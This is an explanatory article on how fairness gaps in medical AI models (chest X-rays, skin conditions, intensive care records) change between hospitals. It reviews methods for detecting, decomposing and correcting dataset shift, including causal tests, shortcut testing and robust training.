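They did use group labels in a test on skin images. The training data came from the United States and included at most 100 images of the less common sex. On an Australian dataset, adding synthetic images raised the detection rate for three dangerous skin conditions by 63.5% relative to the baseline and cut the gap between the sexes by a factor of 7.5. But the diffusion model that made the synthetic images had also trained on unlabelled images from outside sources, including Australia. A hospital can do the same only if it has images from the place where it will use the classifier.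 The diffusion model in the chest X-ray test did not train on such images.

### Later tests of mitigation

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to these findings, although none repeats Yang and colleagues' experiment. In *From Detection to Mitigation*, Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) used the same two collections in the opposite direction, developing their method on CheXpert and testing it on both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. They kept a network's representation and replaced its last layer with XGBoost, a classifier made of many decision trees. They also selected training examples automatically, starting with 15,000 labelled images and adding the 2,000 with the most uncertain predictions in each of ten rounds.

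The combination narrowed gaps by sex, age and race at both hospitals without removing demographic information from the representation it started with. A linear classifier could predict sex from that representation with an AUC of 0.93, age with 0.82 and race with 0.77. This suggests that changing how a classifier uses a representation can be enough to narrow the gaps.

Mottez and colleagues' result is hard to compare with the others because they measured fairness using the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on prevalence. A classifier that guesses at random scores about 0.18 for detecting an enlarged heart in CheXpert's Black patients and 0.12 in its white patients, because 18.3% and 11.5% of them have the condition. If that difference in prevalence disappeared, the gap between the two groups' scores would change even if the error rates did not.

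They also give false-negative rates for effusion in women. After mitigation, the rate fell from 15.9% to 14.9% for white women and from 15.4% to 14.3% for Black women, but rose from 13.6% to 13.9% for Asian women. The largest gap fell from 2.3 percentage points to 1.0, mostly because the rates for white and Black women fell and partly because the rate for Asian women rose slightly.

Adversarial removal has also had some success in newer models. *AdFair-CLIP* (2025) applies it to CLIP, a network that learns to match images with text. In a transfer-learning test, this improved fairness over standard CLIP by about 32% for both race and gender, averaged over five measures. An earlier method, FairCLIP, improved fairness for race by 34% without further training but by only 14% after transfer. These averages do not show whether any group's diagnoses became worse.

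Other results cast doubt on choosing a model by how much demographic information it encodes. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, kept the foundation model Rad-DINO fixed and trained small networks on top of it to detect eight findings. Race was hardest to predict from the representations of networks that used only Rad-DINO's early layers, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.88 compared with about 0.95 for the late layers. Yet these early-layer networks had some of the largest gaps between groups.

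This does not refute the correlation Yang and colleagues found. Gupta and colleagues measured gaps in AUC instead of error rates, and tested only on MIMIC-CXR. The encoding in their experiment also came mostly from a network that had never trained on the diagnoses, so its strength is weaker evidence of how a classifier uses the information.

Lotfinia and colleagues found that pretraining made little difference to the gaps in false alarms. Within hospitals, the median gap between race groups was 9.2 percentage points for publicly available networks, 9.6 for networks pretrained on racially balanced data and 9.3 for a network with random parameters. Removing demographic terms from the radiology reports used in pretraining did not help either.

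A group with fewer false alarms could also have more missed findings, so a lower false-alarm rate did not mean better care. Among patients under 40 in MIMIC-CXR, the typical model gave false alarms for 13% of Hispanic or Latino patients without the finding and 28% of white patients without it. It detected the finding in 50% of the Hispanic or Latino patients who had it and 70% of the white patients who had it. The shared threshold was in effect stricter for Hispanic or Latino patients. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining each group's threshold at each hospital before retraining a model, though they did not test whether new thresholds would remove the gaps.

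Few developers check how their models treat different groups, let alone at a second hospital. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviews 78 studies of models that identify the standard views in pregnancy scans. Only 27 tested a model at a centre that had not supplied training data, and the median fall in accuracy there was 6.4 percentage points. Eleven compared results between groups of mothers, and five found significant gaps of more than five points. None prospectively tested a method for reducing such gaps, using patients who arrived after the researchers had fixed their plan.

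## How can the shift be identified and corrected for?

A hospital that finds a new gap between groups needs to know what has changed before choosing a remedy. Correcting a model's probabilities for a new prevalence helps if prevalence has changed, but does nothing about unfamiliar images from a new scanner. Yang and colleagues' decomposition shows which group's error rate rose or fell, but not why. To look for the reason, Schrouff and colleagues developed a statistical test that checks separately whether the environment directly affects each variable.

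### Testing for each kind of change

The test has five steps:

1. Draw a causal graph of the attributes, the label and the inputs.
2. Choose a variable $U$, such as the diagnosis, and find its direct causes $V$ in the graph, such as age and sex.
3. Weight the patients so that these causes have the same distribution at both sites.
4. Compare the weighted average of $U$ at the two sites. A significant difference is evidence of an arrow from the environment $S$ to $U$.
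5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other variable.

The hypothesis under test is that the variable depends on its causes in the same way at both sites:

$$P(U \mid V, S=0) = P(U \mid V, S=1)$$

Without the weights, a change in the causes could look like a change in $U$. At site $s$, a patient whose causes have the value $v$ receives a weight proportional to $1/P(V=v \mid S=s)$, so patients of a common type count for less. If there are too many types of patient to count, the weights can be calculated from the probabilities of a classifier that predicts the site from the causes. Schrouff and colleagues calculate the weights on one part of the data and compare the averages on another, using many random resamples.

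An image has too many pixels to compare one by one, so the researchers train a network at the original site to predict the diagnosis from the image, then compare the network's outputs between sites.

The next table shows the test applied to the diagnosis in the pneumonia example. Prevalence in the training population is 20% before and after weighting.

| New hospital | Prevalence, men and women | Overall prevalence | Prevalence after weighting | Does the test find a change in the diagnosis? |
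|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women are 80% of patients | 30% and 10% | 14% | 20% | No, correctly |
| Prevalence has halved | 15% and 5% | 10% | 10% | Yes, correctly |
| The correlation has vanished | 20% and 20% | 20% | 20% | No, incorrectly |

In the last row, the fall in prevalence among men cancels out the rise among women. The test compares averages, so it misses this kind of vanishing correlation when the groups are equally large. Testing men and women separately avoids the problem. An 80% chance of detecting the change requires about 300 men and 200 women from each hospital, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions.

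The data needed from the new site depend on which causal arrow is being tested. Ages and sexes are enough to test whether the mix of patients has changed. Testing for a change in the labels also requires diagnoses, and testing for a change in the images requires images with diagnoses. A hospital must therefore label some of its own cases before it can run the full test.

### Why finding no difference does not prove stability

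Schrouff and colleagues checked the test on skin images. When they compared random samples of the same data, the test wrongly reported a change in the labels between 2% and 8.5% of the time, depending on the condition, compared with an intended rate of 5%. They then removed cases so that the remaining acne patients were about ten years older on average. The test correctly found changes in age and in the labels, but not in the images.

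The researchers also checked their test by shuffling the labels at random and leaving the images alone. The test found changes in the labels for 19 of 27 conditions and no change in the images, which they count as a success. But shuffling does change $P(X \mid Y, A)$, because most images labelled as acne no longer show acne. The test missed this change, perhaps because averaging over all the conditions hid it.

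Condensing an image also discards information, so the test cannot detect differences that are missing from the network's outputs. Small samples and extreme weights make real differences harder to detect. If a classifier can tell from the causes which site nearly every patient came from, few patients are comparable across the two sites, and those few receive very large weights. Schrouff and colleagues therefore capped the weights at 10. They recommend using the test to find possible problems, not to certify that a variable is stable.

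### Skin conditions in a new country

They applied the test in two cases where fairness at one site did not carry over to another. In the first, a network used photographs and the patient's age and sex to sort cases into 26 common skin conditions and a category for all others. It was trained on 12,024 cases from an American teledermatology service and tested on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the correct condition was among the network's top three.

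| Age | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5 | 81.9 |
| 30–44 | 88.4 | 80.2 |
| 45–64 | 88.9 | 74.7 |
| 65–89 | 87.8 | 69.0 |

The largest gap between age groups rose from 1.05 to 12.86 percentage points. A developer with only the American data would have had little reason to expect this.

The test detected shifts in demographics, labels and images. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. Three conditions still differed in prevalence after weighting for age and sex. The condensed images also differed after weighting for age, sex and condition. One visible difference was the number of photographs per case. Among women aged 65 or over with seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless skin growth, the median was three in the United States and five in Colombia, though the Colombian figure comes from only 18 cases.

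Changes in how common each condition was cannot fully explain the new gap, because accuracy for seborrhoeic keratosis alone increased with age in Colombia but not in the United States.

The same network had a larger age gap, 21 percentage points, on 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. The test found differences in the labels for 25 of the 27 categories in these cases. The clinics see different patients, and the larger sample also made differences easier to detect. Some of these labels came from biopsies, while groups of clinicians supplied the American labels. The test cannot distinguish such a difference in labelling from a difference in disease, because both appear as an arrow from $S$ to $Y$.

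### Intensive care records

The second case used medical records instead of images. A network used the first 24 hours of a patient's records to predict whether the patient would stay in intensive care for more than three days. It trained on patients in a Boston hospital's general units (17,641 patients) and was tested on patients in the hospital's cardiac units (10,442 patients).

The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was about 7 percentage points in both kinds of unit, but patients aged 45 to 64 had below-average results compared with younger patients in the general units and above-average results in the cardiac units.

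Schrouff and colleagues then adjusted the network's predictions after training, once to satisfy demographic parity across age groups and once to satisfy equalized odds. Both adjustments used only data from the general units. The table's first row comes from the parity adjustment and the others from the equalized-odds adjustment.

| Gap between age groups | General units, after adjustment | Cardiac units, before | Cardiac units, after |
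|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.00001 | 0.066 | 0.078 |
| Equalized odds | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy (percentage points) | 0.8 | 7 | 11.4 |

The increase in the parity gap is within the variation between training runs, but the equalized-odds gap more than tripled, probably because the adjustment compensated for errors specific to the general units. If it favoured the 45-to-64 group there, it would have widened the gap in the cardiac units, where that group already did well.

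The test found direct effects of the type of unit on age and sex, on five of 30 existing illnesses, and on treatments. It found no significant effect on laboratory results and vital signs (p = 0.45) or on the length of stay (p = 0.18). These two negative results are weak evidence, because a classifier could predict the type of unit from the causes with 87% accuracy. The reason for admission, which the researchers left out, probably influenced everything else.

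### How much did each change contribute?

A hospital that knows several things have changed still has to work out which one to fix first. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide a change in a model's performance among its causes. They calculate how much performance changes when each cause is added to those before it, averaged over every possible order of the causes. This average is the Shapley value, which is used in game theory to divide a joint result fairly among its contributors.

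Suppose the correlation between sex and pneumonia vanishes at a hospital that also has a new scanner, which shows the shadow in 40% of healthy patients. With a threshold of 0.4, the model that uses sex would have the following error rates.

| What has changed | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% |
| Prevalence only | 20% |
| Scanner only | 22% |
| Both | 28% |

The change in prevalence adds 5 percentage points if it comes first and 6 if it comes after the scanner change, an average of 5.5. The scanner change adds 7 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, an average of 7.5. The two averages add up to the full increase of 13 points. Repeating the calculation separately for men and women would show how much each change contributed to a fairness gap.

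No real hospital corresponds to the two middle rows, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the results for those rows by reweighting patients from the original site. This requires a correct causal graph whose variables are all observed. Everything found at the new site must also have been possible at the original one. A scanner that produces images unlike any in the training data would violate that condition.

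### Testing whether the model uses a shortcut

A developer can also examine the model before looking for a second site. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, vary how strongly a network encodes a sensitive attribute and check whether its fairness changes. If stronger encoding consistently makes the network less fair, they conclude that it is using the attribute as a shortcut.

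Their main experiment used the NIH chest X-rays, with effusion as the diagnosis and age as the attribute. The steps were:

1. Add a second output to the network that predicts age from the same representation as the diagnosis.
2. Multiply the gradient from this output by a chosen number. A positive number makes the representation encode age more strongly. A negative number works like gradient reversal and weakens the encoding.
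3. Train five networks for each of 25 such numbers, 125 in total.
4. Freeze each network and fit a linear model that predicts age from its representation. A larger average error means weaker encoding.
5. Measure how much the true-positive and false-positive rates change with age, and correlate this unfairness with the error in predicting age.

A network trained only to predict age had an average error of 6.4 years, while guessing the average age every time gave an error of 13.6 years. The test is reliable only if the errors of the 125 networks cover most of the range between these two values.

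Brown and colleagues also removed some patients to make the correlation between age and effusion stronger or weaker, and repeated the test on a model for acne. A negative correlation in the table means that networks that encoded age more strongly were less fair.

| Data | Difference in average age between patients with and without the condition | Correlation between age error and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
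| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.22 (p = 0.016) |
| Effusion, stronger link with age | 11.2 years | −0.67 (p < 0.001) |
| Effusion, balanced by age | Close to zero | 0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 (p = 0.07) |

The test detected the shortcut when the researchers strengthened it and found none when they balanced the data. Balancing did not lower the average AUC, which was 0.883 compared with 0.882 on the original data.

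The experiment also shows that how strongly a network encodes age is, on its own, a poor measure of unfairness. Among networks that could predict age to within about nine years, those trained on balanced data were almost perfectly fair, while those trained on the data with the stronger link had error rates that changed by about 47% per decade of age.

In a test on CheXpert, networks that encoded race more strongly had larger equalized-odds gaps in detecting an enlarged heart. Some networks with weaker encoding were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

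The acne model was less sensitive in older patients, but Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was not responsible. They suggest that acne may look different in older people or that label quality may vary. The evidence against a shortcut is thin. The correlation of −0.18 for acne is close to the −0.22 that they count as a shortcut for effusion, and training more networks might have made it significant. They also say that the test detects whether a shortcut is present and does not measure its strength.

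The test does not involve a second hospital, but any unfairness in error rates found this way will persist at another hospital if only the prevalence within groups differs there. If the images also differ, the result may not hold there.

### Corrections that depend on what stays the same

If only the prevalence within groups has changed, a hospital can use methods described earlier, such as resampling the training data to the expected correlation or correcting the model's probabilities for the new prevalences. Other methods suit other shifts. Singh and colleagues select inputs using a causal graph. Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, train against the worst labels the new patients might plausibly have. Taturyan and colleagues combine predictors so that the result is stable across different mixes of groups.

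| Method | What must stay the same | Needed from the new site | Can it handle image pixels? | Can it handle a vanishing correlation in an image task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting inputs | How the chosen inputs relate to the label, and their distribution within groups (for equalized odds, within each label and group) | No data, but knowledge of what may change | Not usefully | No |
| Robust training | $P(Y \mid X, A)$ | Inputs and groups, without labels | Untested | No |
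| Stability across groups, for equal true-positive rates | $P(X \mid Y, A)$ and $P(Y)$ | Nothing | Possible in principle, untested | Yes |

### Selecting inputs with a causal graph

Singh and colleagues use the following algorithm to find inputs that meet both the accuracy condition and the fairness condition:

1. Train a model on every possible subset of the inputs and rank the subsets by error on held-out data from the original site.
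2. Starting with the most accurate subset, use the causal graph to check both conditions.
3. Train a new model with a fairness constraint on the first subset that passes.

The number of subsets doubles with each additional input, so 20 inputs have more than a million. Singh and colleagues suggest first discarding inputs with little predictive value.

In one simulated example, clinics predict flu from a patient's age group, exposure to the virus and body temperature. Some clinics measure temperature less reliably than others, and the mix of ages also varies between clinics. A model that uses temperature becomes less accurate as the differences between clinics grow. A model without temperature stays accurate, but its error rates differ widely between age groups. Adding a fairness constraint removes most of these differences with little loss of accuracy. When the clinics hardly differ, however,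 leaving out temperature discards useful information unnecessarily.

Singh and colleagues prove that the chosen classifier has the lowest worst-case error of any fair classifier, across all populations that meet the conditions. The proof covers demographic parity, equal true-positive rates and equal true-negative rates, but not full equalized odds.

The method is poorly suited to images. When Schrouff and colleagues applied its conditions to tasks in which the disease causes the image, they found that a new camera would leave only the demographic attributes as permitted inputs, so the model would diagnose patients from their age and sex alone. Selecting individual pixels would not help, because a pixel has no fixed medical meaning.

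The result also depends on the causal graph. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied income prediction with American census data. An algorithm that infers causal graphs from data could not determine whether gender affects occupation or the reverse. They generated artificial data from both versions of the graph and trained models without some of the inputs. If gender affected occupation, dropping working hours and marital status increased the gap in true-positive rates by 0.15. If occupation affected gender, dropping inputs reduced the gap in every case they tried, by up to 0.13. The original data fit both graphs equally well, so a developer would need outside knowledge to choose between them.

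### Training against the worst plausible labels

Rezaei and colleagues assume a covariate shift, in which the mix of patients changes but the correct prediction for each patient does not. Their method uses labelled data from the original site and unlabelled data from the new one. It works like a game in which a predictor $P$ chooses probabilities for the new patients and an adversary $Q$ chooses their labels:

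$$\min_{P}\;\max_{Q}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{new},\,Q}\big[-\log P(Y \mid X, A)\big] + \mu\, F(P,Q)$$

Here $F$ is the estimated gap in true-positive rates at the new site, and $\mu$ is its weight. The adversary tries to make the total as large as possible, but its labels must reproduce the relationships between inputs and labels found at the original site. They must also match an estimate of how many people in each group are positive at the new site. Training has four steps:

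1. Estimate how common each kind of patient is at the original site relative to the new one.
2. Fit a robust model without a fairness penalty, and use it to estimate the number of positive cases in each group at the new site.
3. Update the predictor and the adversary until they meet the constraints.
4. Adjust $\mu$ until the estimated gap is zero, repeating step 3 for each value.

Without the fairness penalty, the model's probabilities have the form

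$$P(y \mid x, a) \propto \exp\left(\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x,a)}{P_{\text{new}}(x,a)}\; \theta \cdot \phi(x,y)\right)$$

where $\phi$ describes the inputs and label numerically and $\theta$ holds the learned parameters. For a kind of patient who was rare at the original site but is common at the new one, the ratio is close to zero, so the probability of a positive label is close to 50%. The model becomes less confident where it has less relevant experience.

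Rezaei and colleagues tested the method on four tabular datasets with 452 to 6,167 people each, covering reoffending, credit, drug use and heart rhythm. They created three strengths of shift for each dataset. In 10 of the 12 settings, their method had the smallest gap in true-positive rates of the seven methods compared. In four of those ten, its prediction error was also as low as the best alternative's.

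The experiments did not include images, where the ratio in step 1 would be much harder to estimate. Even the tabular inputs were reduced to two dimensions before the ratio was estimated, and the results on the drug-use data were sensitive to errors in the estimate.

The method's assumption also fails when a correlation vanishes in an image task. At the second hospital in the pneumonia example, 32% of women have the shadow, up from 26% in training. If the hospital assumes that the correct prediction for each woman is unchanged, it will estimate that about 12% of women have pneumonia:

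$$0.32 \times 0.308 + 0.68 \times 0.027 = 0.117$$

If it assumes instead that the shadow still appears in 80% of sick women and 20% of healthy ones, it can solve

$$0.32 = 0.80\,p + 0.20\,(1-p)$$

and obtain the true prevalence, $p = 0.20$. The unlabelled scans are the same in both calculations. The hospital has to know which kind of shift has occurred to interpret them correctly.

### Fairness across a range of group proportions

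The rate that Taturyan and colleagues keep stable is the overall rate of positive predictions if the goal is demographic parity, and the overall true-positive rate if the goal is equal true-positive rates. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose 30 different group proportions, and train a predictor for each on the original data, weighted to have that proportion.
2. Calculate the rate that each predictor would have at 60 further proportions.
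3. Find the weighted average of the predictors that has the lowest estimated error while keeping the rate close to a target $t$.
4. Use this average to make predictions, without needing to know anyone's group.

If $\Phi(\pi_j)$ is the combined predictor's rate when one group makes up a share $\pi_j$ of the relevant population, the condition in step 3 is

$$\frac{1}{60}\sum_{j=1}^{60}\big(\Phi(\pi_j) - t\big)^2 \le \delta$$

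where $\delta$ sets how strict the condition is. A model can fail it because its rate varies with the mix of groups or because its rate is stable but far from the target. An ordinary fairness constraint addresses only the first problem.

In their most realistic test, Taturyan and colleagues trained models on incomes in California and tested them in 11 other states, where between 68% and 95% of residents were white. The table gives results for the version that aims for equal true-positive rates. The last column gives the largest distance from the target in any state.

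| Method | Accuracy | Average gap between groups | Largest distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.1% | 0.081 | 0.060 |
| Fairness constraint in training | 76.3% | 0.036 | 0.142 |
| Post-processing | 75.4% | 0.057 | 0.112 |
| Stability method | 76.5% | 0.022 | 0.030 |

The stability method did best on every measure. The last column gives it an advantage, though, because the target came from the ordinary model's results in California and the other fairness methods were not set to meet it. On the older AdultCensus data, using the stability method to enforce demographic parity lowered accuracy more than the alternatives did.

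All the experiments used logistic regression on tabular data. The algorithm could also combine image networks, but a hospital would have to train 30 of them, and they might turn out nearly identical because weighting often has little effect on large networks.

When only a correlation disappears, any classifier with equal true-positive rates across groups in training will keep them equal, so this method adds only control over the overall rate.

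### When several things change at once

None of these corrections would have been enough for the skin images, where demographics, labels and images all shifted. Schrouff and colleagues instead tried training on more varied data, adding the Australian and New Zealand cases to the American ones, which roughly doubled the training set. When they tested the new network in Colombia, overall accuracy transferred better, but the gap between age groups was still 11.4 percentage points, compared with 11.5 for the original network when judged by its first choice of diagnosis.

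Other methods use a few labelled cases from the new site to adapt the model. Each site then gets its own model, and Schrouff and colleagues doubt that these methods would work for tasks as complex as predicting outcomes from hospital records.

One recommendation is to collect data early from the places where a model might be used. A hospital could also run the model for a while without letting it affect care, then compare its predictions with the eventual diagnoses. This would show the model's error rates for each group at that hospital and provide the labelled cases needed to test what has changed.
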